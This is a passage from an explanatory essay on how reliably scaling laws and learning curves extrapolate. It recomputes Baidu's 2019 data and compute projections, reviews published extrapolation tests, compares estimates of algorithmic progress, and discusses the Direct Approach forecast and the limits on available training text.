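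But faster hardware was probably not essential for the text targets. OLMo 2 1B trained on less than a quarter of the compute that DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero in 2017. In 2019, developers lacked the 4 trillion tokens of prepared text and a well-tested way to train a small network on it with thousands of characters of context.

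## How large are the errors when a learning curve is extrapolated?

For language models, a good formula has predicted the loss to within about 0.5% for networks more than ten times the size of the largest one in the fit. For image classifiers, extrapolating to ten times as much data has often failed. The 2019 projection extended its curves to 33 to 24,000 times the size of the largest dataset Baidu had measured. Over that range, a 10% error in the slope changes the projected amount of data by up to a factor of two, and leaving out an error floor can change it by a factor of about 60.

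### A small error in the slope

Taking the logarithm of the data-multiplier formula gives:

ln(data multiplier) = ln(current error / target error) / |β_g|

For a given target, the logarithm of the multiplier is inversely proportional to the exponent, so an exponent that is a few percent too small makes the logarithm too large by nearly the same percentage. The resulting error in the multiplier grows with the size of the projection. A 10% error in the logarithm changes a tenfold projection by a factor of 1.26 and a 971-fold projection by a factor of two.

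| Domain | Published data multiplier | With a slope 10% steeper | With a slope 10% shallower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, words | 100× | 66× | 170× |
| Language, characters | 971× | 520× | 2,100× |
| Translation | 750× | 410× | 1,600× |
| Speech | 33× | 24× | 49× |
| Images | 81× | 54× | 130× |

Errors in the extrapolation change the compute estimate more than the data estimate, because the number of parameters also depends on the amount of data. For the character model, the same 10% errors change the compute multiplier from 440,000 to about 140,000 or 1.9 million.

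The published margins on the exponents are much smaller than 10%. The 1% margin for the word model changes its data multiplier by only about 5%. But these margins describe how tightly the points fit a line, and the choice of experiment matters more. For the character model, the exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured with two optimisers give multipliers of 660 (Adam) and 750 (SGD), while the published multiplier is 971.

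The model-size exponent adds further uncertainty. At 971 times the data, the SGD exponent of 0.78 gives 210 times the parameters, and the Adam exponent of 0.92 gives 560 times. The choice of optimiser therefore changes the projected model size and compute by a factor of 2.6. The 2019 projection used an exponent of 0.89.

### Checking the 2019 table against itself

Hestness and colleagues printed the constant α and the exponent β_g for each domain, so anyone can recompute the starting errors and the multipliers.

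| Domain | Starting error, printed | Starting error, recomputed | Data multiplier, printed | Data multiplier, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, words | 3.37 nats | 3.37 nats | 100× | 104× |
| Language, characters | 1.30 bits | 1.24 bits | 971× | 836× |
| Translation | 28% | 28% | 750× | 750× |
| Speech | 9.5% | 9.4% | 33× | 19.5× |
| Images | 19.4% | 19.4% | 81× | 80.5× |

Three rows agree, apart from rounding. The character row also agrees if the exponent is −0.090 instead of the printed −0.092. That value gives both the 971× and the printed starting error of 1.30 bits, so the projection probably used it. A 2% difference in the exponent therefore changes the amount of data by 16%.

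In the speech row, 33 times the data reduces the error to 3.4%, below the printed target of 4%. Reaching 4% would take 19.5 times the data (about 230,000 hours of audio instead of 394,000) and less than half the compute. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The character row also has a problem with σ, the constant for network size. In the other four rows, the printed σ reproduces the size of the starting network. In the character row it gives 3.7 billion parameters, about 12 times the 320 million obtained by dividing the projected 146 billion parameters by the multiplier of 456. A misprinted power of ten would explain most of the gap. If the printed σ is correct, the target network and its compute are both about 12 times larger than published.

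### Adding a floor to the word model's curve

These discrepancies are small next to the effect of the formula. Suppose the word model's cross-entropy has a floor of 2.0 nats, and the rest falls as a power law. The floored curve should still pass through the starting point of 3.37 nats with the slope that Baidu measured, −0.066. Only 1.37 of the 3.37 nats can shrink, so the reducible part has to fall faster than the total:

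exponent of the reducible part = −0.066 × 3.37 / 1.37 = −0.162

The target of 2.48 nats is 0.48 nats above the floor. Cutting the loss above the floor from 1.37 to 0.48 nats takes (1.37 / 0.48)^(1/0.162), or about 640, times as much data. The next table gives the result for other floors.

| Floor (nats per word) | Data multiplier |
|---|---|
| None | 104× |
| 1.0 | 150× |
| 1.5 | 230× |
| 2.0 | 640× |
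| 2.3 | 5,300× |
| 2.4 | 53,000× |
| 2.48 or more | No amount of data is enough |

The earlier recalculation with DeepMind's exponents gave only 42 times the data for a floor of 2.0, because DeepMind found that the reducible loss falls much faster with data (an exponent of −0.28). Two reasonable ways of adding the same floor therefore give data requirements that differ by a factor of 15, one above the original projection and one below it.

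Such a floor would have been hard to detect in the Baidu measurements. A curve with a floor of 2.0 nats that meets the straight line at both ends of their 400-fold range differs from it by at most about 2% in between, close to the 1.5% gap between Baidu's two-layer and four-layer LSTMs. But reaching the target on this curve takes about 6,000 times the data.

A floor would also push the errors above the line at the largest sizes. The Baidu errors did drift above it, but better training settings closed much of the gap, so the drift alone doesn't show that a floor was near.

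### Which formula?

Viering and Loog list 14 formulas that researchers have fitted to learning curves, including exponentials, logarithms and several kinds of power law. They consider a non-zero floor necessary for any challenging real problem, and report that a power law with a floor often fits best.

The evidence is mixed. In one reviewed study of a decision-tree method on 121 datasets, at least one formula fitted the learning curve well in 86 cases. An exponential with a floor had the lowest error in 64 of those cases, and a power law with a floor in 13. The study measured error only on the points used to fit the formulas, so it doesn't show which formula extrapolates better.

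Viering and Loog criticise the Baidu work for considering no rival formulas and not analysing how well the power law fits. They accept that later studies support power laws over many orders of magnitude, but consider the power law only a good candidate. They recommend treating extrapolation like any other prediction task, by holding back some points of the learning curve and testing the fitted formula on them. Otherwise a flexible formula can fit noise in the early points.

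Theory doesn't provide a single curve shape to use for extrapolation. Viering and Loog describe a result showing that if a learner could in principle fit the problem perfectly, the best possible learning curve can be exponential, a power law or arbitrarily slow, depending on the set of functions the learner can choose from.

Yan and colleagues found that 28% of the learning curves for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, either rose at some point or failed to show steadily diminishing returns, twice the rate across their whole database. The usual formulas fitted such curves noticeably worse. Like the rest of the database, this figure provides little evidence about large image or language networks.

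### Tests on images: estimating how much data to collect

Lucas, Acuna and colleagues at NVIDIA tested the Baidu kind of calculation directly in *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022). They trained networks on part of a dataset, fitted four formulas to the results, and compared the predictions with the scores of networks trained on larger parts. The formulas were a power law with a constant, a logarithm, an arctangent curve and an algebraic curve. The tests covered image classification, object detection and segmentation, which labels each region of an image.

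The table shows the typical error of two of them on ImageNet, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Share of ImageNet in the fit | Power law | Arctangent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.9 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 10.1 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 0.7 |

The power law predicted accuracy poorly when fitted to a tenth of the data and only moderately well when fitted to half. Even a small error in predicted accuracy could come with a large error in the estimated amount of data needed. In one example, a network needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Formulas fitted to 600,000 images were off by 1 to 6 points in predicting accuracy at 900,000 images, and by 120,000 to 310,000 images in estimating how many the network needed.

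The arctangent was even worse at estimating how much data was needed when Lucas and colleagues fitted it to a tenth of ImageNet. It had the lowest error in predicting accuracy, but its estimate was about 4.5 million images, five times as many as needed. Learning curves are nearly flat at large dataset sizes, so a formula that slightly underestimates accuracy greatly overestimates the data needed to reach a target.

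Lucas and colleagues then simulated a team that collects data, retrains, refits the formula and collects again. Starting from a tenth of ImageNet, a team that relied on the power law and collected only once could end up with as little as 43% of the data it needed. With five rounds, the worst case was 85%. They also tested aiming for a slightly higher accuracy than the real target, with a margin learned from another dataset. With this correction and five rounds, a team using the power law collected at least 107% of the data it needed on ImageNet. With a single round, the same correction called for about 25 times as much data as needed on one segmentation task.

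They also used the spread between formulas as a rough margin of error. For image classification, the true requirement fell between the lowest and highest estimates from eight formulas more than 80% of the time. That range can be very wide. For one object-detection task, starting from a tenth of the data, the estimates ran from 0.56 to 31 times the true requirement.

### Tests on images: starting from a few examples

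A line fitted too early on the curve can err in the other direction. In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) adapted image networks pretrained on ImageNet to 16 classification tasks. For most tasks, they fitted learning-curve formulas to results from one to five images per class and predicted accuracy for up to the full dataset. The plain power law's predictions were off by 9.2 points on average.

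The reason is visible on log-log axes. With very few examples, the error falls slowly along a curve, and only later does it follow a steeper straight line. A line through the early points is too shallow, so it overestimates the data needed. Jain and colleagues replaced it with a piecewise power law:

- log(error) = θ₁ + θ₂ · log n + θ₃ · (log n)², up to a switching point N
- log(error) = θ₄ + θ₅ · log n, beyond N

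The two pieces join smoothly, so the formula has only four free constants. Five early points aren't enough to locate N, the switching point where the straight part begins, so the team trained a separate program to predict it from the learning curves of other datasets. The average error fell to 5.8 points, and to 3.8 points when they instead used the best N from the full data.

Jain and colleagues reduced the error more by fitting to more data than by replacing the plain power law with a piecewise one. The plain power law's average error was 3.2 points when fitted to 10% to 30% of each dataset and 1.4 points when fitted to up to 50%. The piecewise version's average error was 0.8 points when fitted to up to 50%.

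The errors in the estimated amount of data were far larger. For each task, the team estimated how much data the network needed to match the accuracy it reached with 90% of the dataset. The power law's estimate was more than 1,000 times too high on 3 of the 16 tasks, and 80% too low on a pet breed recognition task. The piecewise law alone also overestimated the data needed for a set of cassava leaf images, by about 90-fold.

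Limiting each round of data collection to the range where the formula's uncertainty stayed small, then refitting, helped most. With up to five such rounds, the average estimates ranged from 20% too low to 2.3 times the true requirement.

This failure applies only partly to the Baidu image curve, which comes from networks trained from scratch and leaves out the region near random guessing. But the curve is straight over only a 32-fold range, and both image studies show that extrapolating from a short range is risky.

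### Tests on language models: predicting the loss

The best evidence for extrapolation comes from language-model loss. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fitted a formula called Farseer to a grid of small networks and small datasets, then used it to predict the loss of larger runs. One of these runs trained a network of 25.1 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of any in the fit, and the prediction was off by 0.47%. The average error across the larger runs was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for DeepMind's three-term formula.

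The errors are small when predicting loss but larger when predicting the amount of data needed to reach a given loss. On a log-log line, a small relative error in the loss becomes a relative error in the data roughly 1/|β_g| times as large. On a curve as flat as the one for Baidu's word model, a 0.5% error in loss means about 8% more or less data, and a 2.7% error means about 50%. For an image classifier with Baidu's top-1 slope, the same two errors would change the data by about 2% and 9%. Near a floor, the curve is flatter still, so the same error in loss produces a larger error in data.

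The fit also depends on how well researchers tune the small networks. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to language models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a network of 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. They varied how many combinations of training settings, such as learning rates, they tried at each scale. No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations. The law appeared with 64 but extrapolated weakly, and it became accurate only with 256. How they counted parameters made little difference.

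Small networks are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A limited search therefore leaves small networks further from their best loss than large ones, which makes the fitted line too steep and the projected data requirement too low. Hestness and colleagues' larger recurrent networks were harder to train well than their smaller ones, which pushes the slope the other way.

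Lourie and colleagues still advise caution about extrapolating the loss itself, because small errors compound. They recommend using small experiments mainly to understand how a design behaves as it grows. Their results are more optimistic than those of an earlier survey they cite, which found scaling laws unreliable for networks with 100 million parameters or fewer.

### From loss to benchmark accuracy

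Users of language models care more about accuracy on tasks than about loss, but accuracy is harder to extrapolate. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related accuracy to loss. Accuracy improved smoothly enough to follow the expected formula on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

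The experimental setup also affected the results. Performance on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell with scale in one study and followed a clean curve in another. Measuring the loss on different text could even reverse which training dataset seemed better. The 39% is the share of curves that were regular in one collection of experiments, so it doesn't measure how large the errors would be for the other tasks.

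Measured errors have been smaller when the extrapolation covers a moderate distance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted a power law for accuracy to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The power law predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute to within 3 points on average. The fit left out runs that scored less than 5 points above random guessing, so it doesn't cover tasks on which small models have yet to make progress. A more flexible formula that allows a bend in the curve did slightly worse overall but better in some cases.

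*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tried to extrapolate further, using the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy at the final step, 1.4 million. Across ten benchmarks, a measure tailored to each task predicted the final accuracy better than either loss or compute. All the points came from a single training run, so this tests extrapolation of a training curve, not a learning curve.

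Predicting without a fixed formula may also reduce the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the records of publicly available models to predict how accuracy would develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves, and it also worked for model families that were not in its training data. Such a predictor needs records of many earlier models, which Baidu did not have in 2019.

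### How far the 2019 curves went beyond the measurements

Hestness and colleagues extrapolated further than the published multipliers indicate. The multipliers are relative to the size of the dataset used by the best existing system, but several of the fitted curves ended well below that size.

| Domain | Largest dataset on the measured curve | Projected dataset | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, words | about 310 million words | 77 billion words | 250× |
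| Language, characters | about 140 million characters | 3.4 trillion characters | 24,000× |
| Translation | 130 million word pieces | 97.4 billion word pieces | 750× |
| Speech | 11,940 hours | 394,000 hours | 33× |
| Images | 800,000 images | 103 million images | 130× |

None of the tests above extrapolated that far. The successful ones extrapolated by about 7 times in compute, 8 to more than 10 times in parameters, and 18 times in training steps. Within that range there is a good case for trusting a well-tuned curve for loss, because the competing formulas still give similar predictions.

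For the word model, the straight line and the curve with a 2.0-nat floor differ by less than 4% in loss at ten times the data of Baidu's largest measurement. If the floor is real, reaching the loss that the line predicts there would take about 22 times the data instead of 10, an error of about a factor of two. At the 2019 target, the error is a factor of 58. A developer who increases the data tenfold, trains a new network and refits the curve would discover the bend long before paying for the full projected training run.

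Speech is the only domain in which the projected dataset lies fairly close to the tested range, but it has few good tests of extrapolation. Some published scaling laws for speech rest on very short ranges. In *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025) fitted a scaling law to 12 results, from four sizes of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser adapted on 20, 35 and 40 hours of music. They treated the law's fit to those same 12 results as strong validation and held none back for a test.

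Their formula has a data exponent of −0.269, so halving the error would take about 13 times the audio. Fitting each network separately between 20 and 40 hours gives exponents from −0.17 for the smallest to −0.42 for the largest, so halving the error would take about 53 times the audio for the smallest and 5 times for the largest. A twofold range of data is too narrow to determine which of these slopes would continue.

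## How do forecasters turn an accuracy target into a compute figure and a date?

A learning curve gives the compute needed to reach a target with one set of methods. To put a date on the target, forecasters also estimate how fast training budgets grow, how fast better methods reduce the compute needed, and whether enough data will exist.

The first two estimates fit into one formula. If the largest training run grows by a factor g each year, and better methods divide the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor a each year, then:

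years to target = ln(compute needed now / largest run now) / ln(g × a)

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of g = 4.1 for notable AI models in general. Spending on compute has recently grown at roughly this rate. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, though these totals cover more than training.

ImageNet shows how such a date can be wrong. Thompson and colleagues' fit with a time trend implies that cutting top-1 error from 9%, the best result in 2022, to 5% takes about 9,000 times more compute. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year (g = 4.1) and better methods halve the requirement every nine months (a = 2.5), the formula gives 3.9 years, or the middle of 2026. The record is still about 9%. One reason is that some of the labels are wrong, which more compute doesn't fix. Another is that g describes AI models in general,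 and developers have put most of the growth into language models.

### Better methods for images

Hernandez and Brown found that training a model to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute after seven years. Over the same period, Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in chips, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient. The two gains multiply, so the same result would have cost about 480 times less. They measured progress at a single accuracy level, which is low by current standards, so the rate may differ at higher accuracy.

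The nine-month halving time in the ImageNet example comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, by Erdil and Besiroglu. The confidence interval for that halving time gives dates from early 2025 to late 2027. Erdil and Besiroglu also found that most of the progress came from methods that save compute rather than data. Years of better methods would therefore reduce Baidu's FLOP figure for images, but most of the 81-fold increase in data would still be needed.

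Little such analysis existed for other domains when *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) appeared. There is now a great deal for language models, but speech recognition still seems to have no comparable estimate.

### Better methods for language

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which part of the improvement comes from the passage of time. The compute needed to reach a given result halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months).

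That fit wrongly assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time, as the study's lead author acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He also reports a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. His own best guess for recent years, including training after the text-prediction stage, is that the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

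Old text-prediction tests are of little use for the newest models, and most newer benchmarks saturate within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, C. They then assumed:

C = k · ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and the estimate of Δb comes from leading models over time. With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, the factor is about 6. The factor depends heavily on k, since one Llama family gives 4 and another gives 20.

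The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the model that reached each capability level with the least training compute. By this measure, the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This rate doesn't apply to a developer trying to reach a new level, because models that catch up can learn from the outputs of larger models, whose training compute isn't counted.

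Several estimates of algorithmic progress are close to 3-fold a year, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 8-month halving time for text prediction, the 3-fold figure that *The Price of Progress* (2025) inferred from the falling price of using open models, and a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Only the first directly measures training compute for a fixed loss.

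Experiments give lower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of published designs and public text collections from seven years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and replacing the 2019 design with the 2025 design reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both reduced it 15-fold, or about 1.57-fold a year, far less than the 44-fold reduction expected from multiplying the two gains. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a similar rate with the data and model size held fixed.

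| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8× (1.8–5.3×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gains over an LSTM, 2012–2023, extrapolated from experiments | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores of leading models | 6× (1–50×) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |
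| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× |

### Progress that depends on scale

The formula for the date treats g and a as independent, but for language models they probably aren't. Gundlach and colleagues found that all the improvements they tested, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, together reduced compute 7.9-fold in small experiments. When they extrapolated the two learning curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the total reduction rose to 3,360-fold. Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and using Hoffmann's rule instead of Kaplan's to divide compute between model size and training data accounts for another factor of 3.7.

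On this account, much of the measured progress came from running a few good designs at larger scale. If budgets stopped growing, the gain over the LSTM would stop growing too. The size of the 3,360 figure is uncertain because it comes from a long extrapolation from small networks, but its direction matches the steeper Transformer curve described earlier.

The rate also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues considered mixture-of-experts Transformers, which send each token through only some of their parameters. As budgets grow, the advantage of these models over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2-fold. Projected compute would therefore shrink much faster starting from one of Baidu's recurrent networks than from a modern Transformer.

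### A projection that shrinks

Hestness and colleagues' figures imply that Baidu's character model would need 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 2019 methods. The table shows how that figure falls at the central rate from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study and at both ends of the study's interval.

| Year | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
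| 2021 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²³ |
| 2023 | 4 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 2025 | 1 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²⁰ |

OLMo 2 1B, a 2025 model that has probably reached the target, took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than three times the central figure. This supports the method only weakly, because the two outer columns differ by a factor of about 600 by 2025. OLMo 2 1B also used much more context than Baidu's model, and the data used to estimate the halving time end in 2023.

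No halving rate would help with a target below the entropy of the text.

### What a single recipe leaves out

The Baidu projections assume that a network starts from random parameters, learns from random slices of one dataset and produces each answer in a single pass, but developers now often depart from these assumptions.

Many networks start from parameters already trained on other data, as CoCa and the newer speech recognisers did. A small network can also learn from a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation. According to Epoch AI's review, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation saves compute only if someone has already trained the teacher.

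Developers also choose their data, and Sorscher and colleagues found in 2022 that discarding the right examples can make error fall exponentially with dataset size. Each halving of the error then takes a fixed number of extra examples, instead of 9.4 times as much data as on Baidu's power-law curve for images. If one halving took a million extra images, ten would take ten million, while the power law would multiply the dataset by more than five billion.

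This requires a reliable way to rank examples by usefulness, and later tests on text have found much smaller gains. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) cites one study in which discarding half the text helped less than tripling the dataset, and another in which careful selection helped about as much as adding 20% more data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which the best collection reportedly gave a 10-fold gain in compute efficiency, although most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other.

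These results, like Patel and Han's 12-fold gain, are multipliers measured at particular sizes, so they don't show that the curve has become exponential. Patel and Han also suspect that selection matters less for large networks, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

Projections of training compute also leave out the compute a model uses to answer. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to such models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, at a much higher cost per answer. Developers can therefore reach the same accuracy with quite different amounts of training compute, depending on how much compute they are willing to use for each answer.

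### The Direct Approach

A 5% error rate is easy to state as a target, but it is harder to say what error would make a language model as good as a person. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed an answer that Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. They ask how much compute a model needs before a skilled judge can no longer tell its writing from a human expert's. The calculation has five steps:

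1. Take Hoffmann's formula for loss. The loss above its floor measures how much the model's text differs from human text. If the floor equals the entropy of human writing, an ideal judge gains about that much evidence, in nats, from each token.
2. Suppose the judge starts with even odds and stops at 90% confidence. The ideal judge then needs about 1.76 / (excess loss) tokens.
3. Multiply by a "slowdown factor", because people notice much less than an ideal judge would.
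4. Choose the length of text over which the model has to pass. Barnett and Besiroglu's reference point is a scientific paper, which Epoch AI puts at about 5,600 tokens.
5. Work out the excess loss at which the judge needs that many tokens, and use Hoffmann's formula to find the compute.

Liu argues in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving a model's excess loss doubles the time it can go undetected. Under Hoffmann's formula, each doubling of that time takes about 90 times the compute.

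The slowdown factor comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. The median answer was 53, the 15th percentile was about 10, and the 85th was 290. The table shows the steps for one paper of 5,600 tokens, and its last column gives the amount of text needed at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Slowdown factor | Excess loss allowed (nats per token) | Training compute (FLOP) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
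| 10 | 0.003 | 10³⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 53 | 0.017 | 2 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 290 | 0.09 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10¹³ |

The result spans more than nine orders of magnitude because of one number taken from a poll. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring that number with an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person wrote it. They also note that the length of text required is largely a matter of intuition.

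Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines this requirement with growth in spending, cheaper hardware and better algorithms to get a date. Each simulation draws a value for every input, and its date is the first year in which the available compute, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, exceeds the requirement. The model forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The default settings give a median date of 2029, a 57% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance that it takes until 2084 or later.

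Sempere (2023) argued in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* that the method gives a conditional upper bound, because a model could transform the economy without passing for a human writer. Barnett and Besiroglu agree, and point out that a program can play Go extremely well in a recognisably inhuman way. Epoch AI responded by multiplying the requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale by 5/7, a factor based on judgement rather than measurement. This lowers the requirement from 2 × 10³¹ to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

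A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that the floor in a scaling law is only the limit for one kind of network trained in one way on one dataset, and may have nothing to do with human ability. This matters because, at a slowdown factor of 53, the model has to come within 0.017 nats of human text. If the floor is 0.02 nats above the true entropy of the text, the judge will always detect the model within the length of a paper, however much compute it was trained with. Hoffmann's floor is not known precisely enough to rule this out.

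Epoch AI says the simulation doesn't represent its authors' overall views. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, another Epoch AI post, puts the chance of transformative AI before 2043 at 47%, far below what the simulation implies. Epoch AI revised the simulation several times between July 2023 and January 2024, changing the assumed rates of algorithmic progress and investment, among other things. It switched off the interactive version in March 2024 and has recorded no changes since, so the published dates don't reflect the newer estimates of algorithmic progress.

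### Is there enough text?

There is enough text to reach Baidu's 2019 targets. The larger data requirement, for the character model, is roughly 750 billion tokens, and Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion. Supply matters for targets much closer to the entropy of text.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of web text from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. Multiplying by the average amount of text per page gives about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of this without losing much quality, and that training on the same text repeatedly could be worth up to five times as much data. After these adjustments, the effective supply is about 400 trillion tokens.

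The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in about four years, which agrees with the paper's median date of 2028 for exhausting the available text. Exhaustion is very likely by 2032, according to the paper. A compute-optimal run on 400 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

At a slowdown factor of 53, the Direct Approach would need about 20 times the effective supply of text, or more than twice the supply after Epoch AI's 5/7 adjustment. At a factor of 290, it would need less than a tenth of that supply. Whether enough text exists therefore depends on the slowdown factor, the same polled number that the compute estimate depends on.

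Developers may run out of training text before 2028 if they train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that using five times the usual number of tokens per parameter would bring the date forward by about a year. Patel and Han write that leading models now use up to 100 times the usual number. At that ratio, a run of only 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use up the effective supply. The 100-fold figure may not apply to the largest models, since Villalobos and colleagues found that the models trained with the most compute tend to exceed the usual ratio by less.

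Other sources of data would help only partly. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using private messages and closed social media would delay running out of data by about a year and a half, but it would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying ten million people to type full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Text written by models is plentiful: by one report, OpenAI's models alone produced 100 billion words a day in 2024. Training on such text works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow rapid AI progress but not stop it.

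That conclusion concerns what AI systems can do, while Baidu's targets and the Direct Approach both depend on how well a model predicts human writing. Villalobos and colleagues warn that models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose information about the original human text. Mixing in human text reduces the problem, but synthetic text is still a less certain substitute for human text in reaching these targets than in teaching skills that a program can check.
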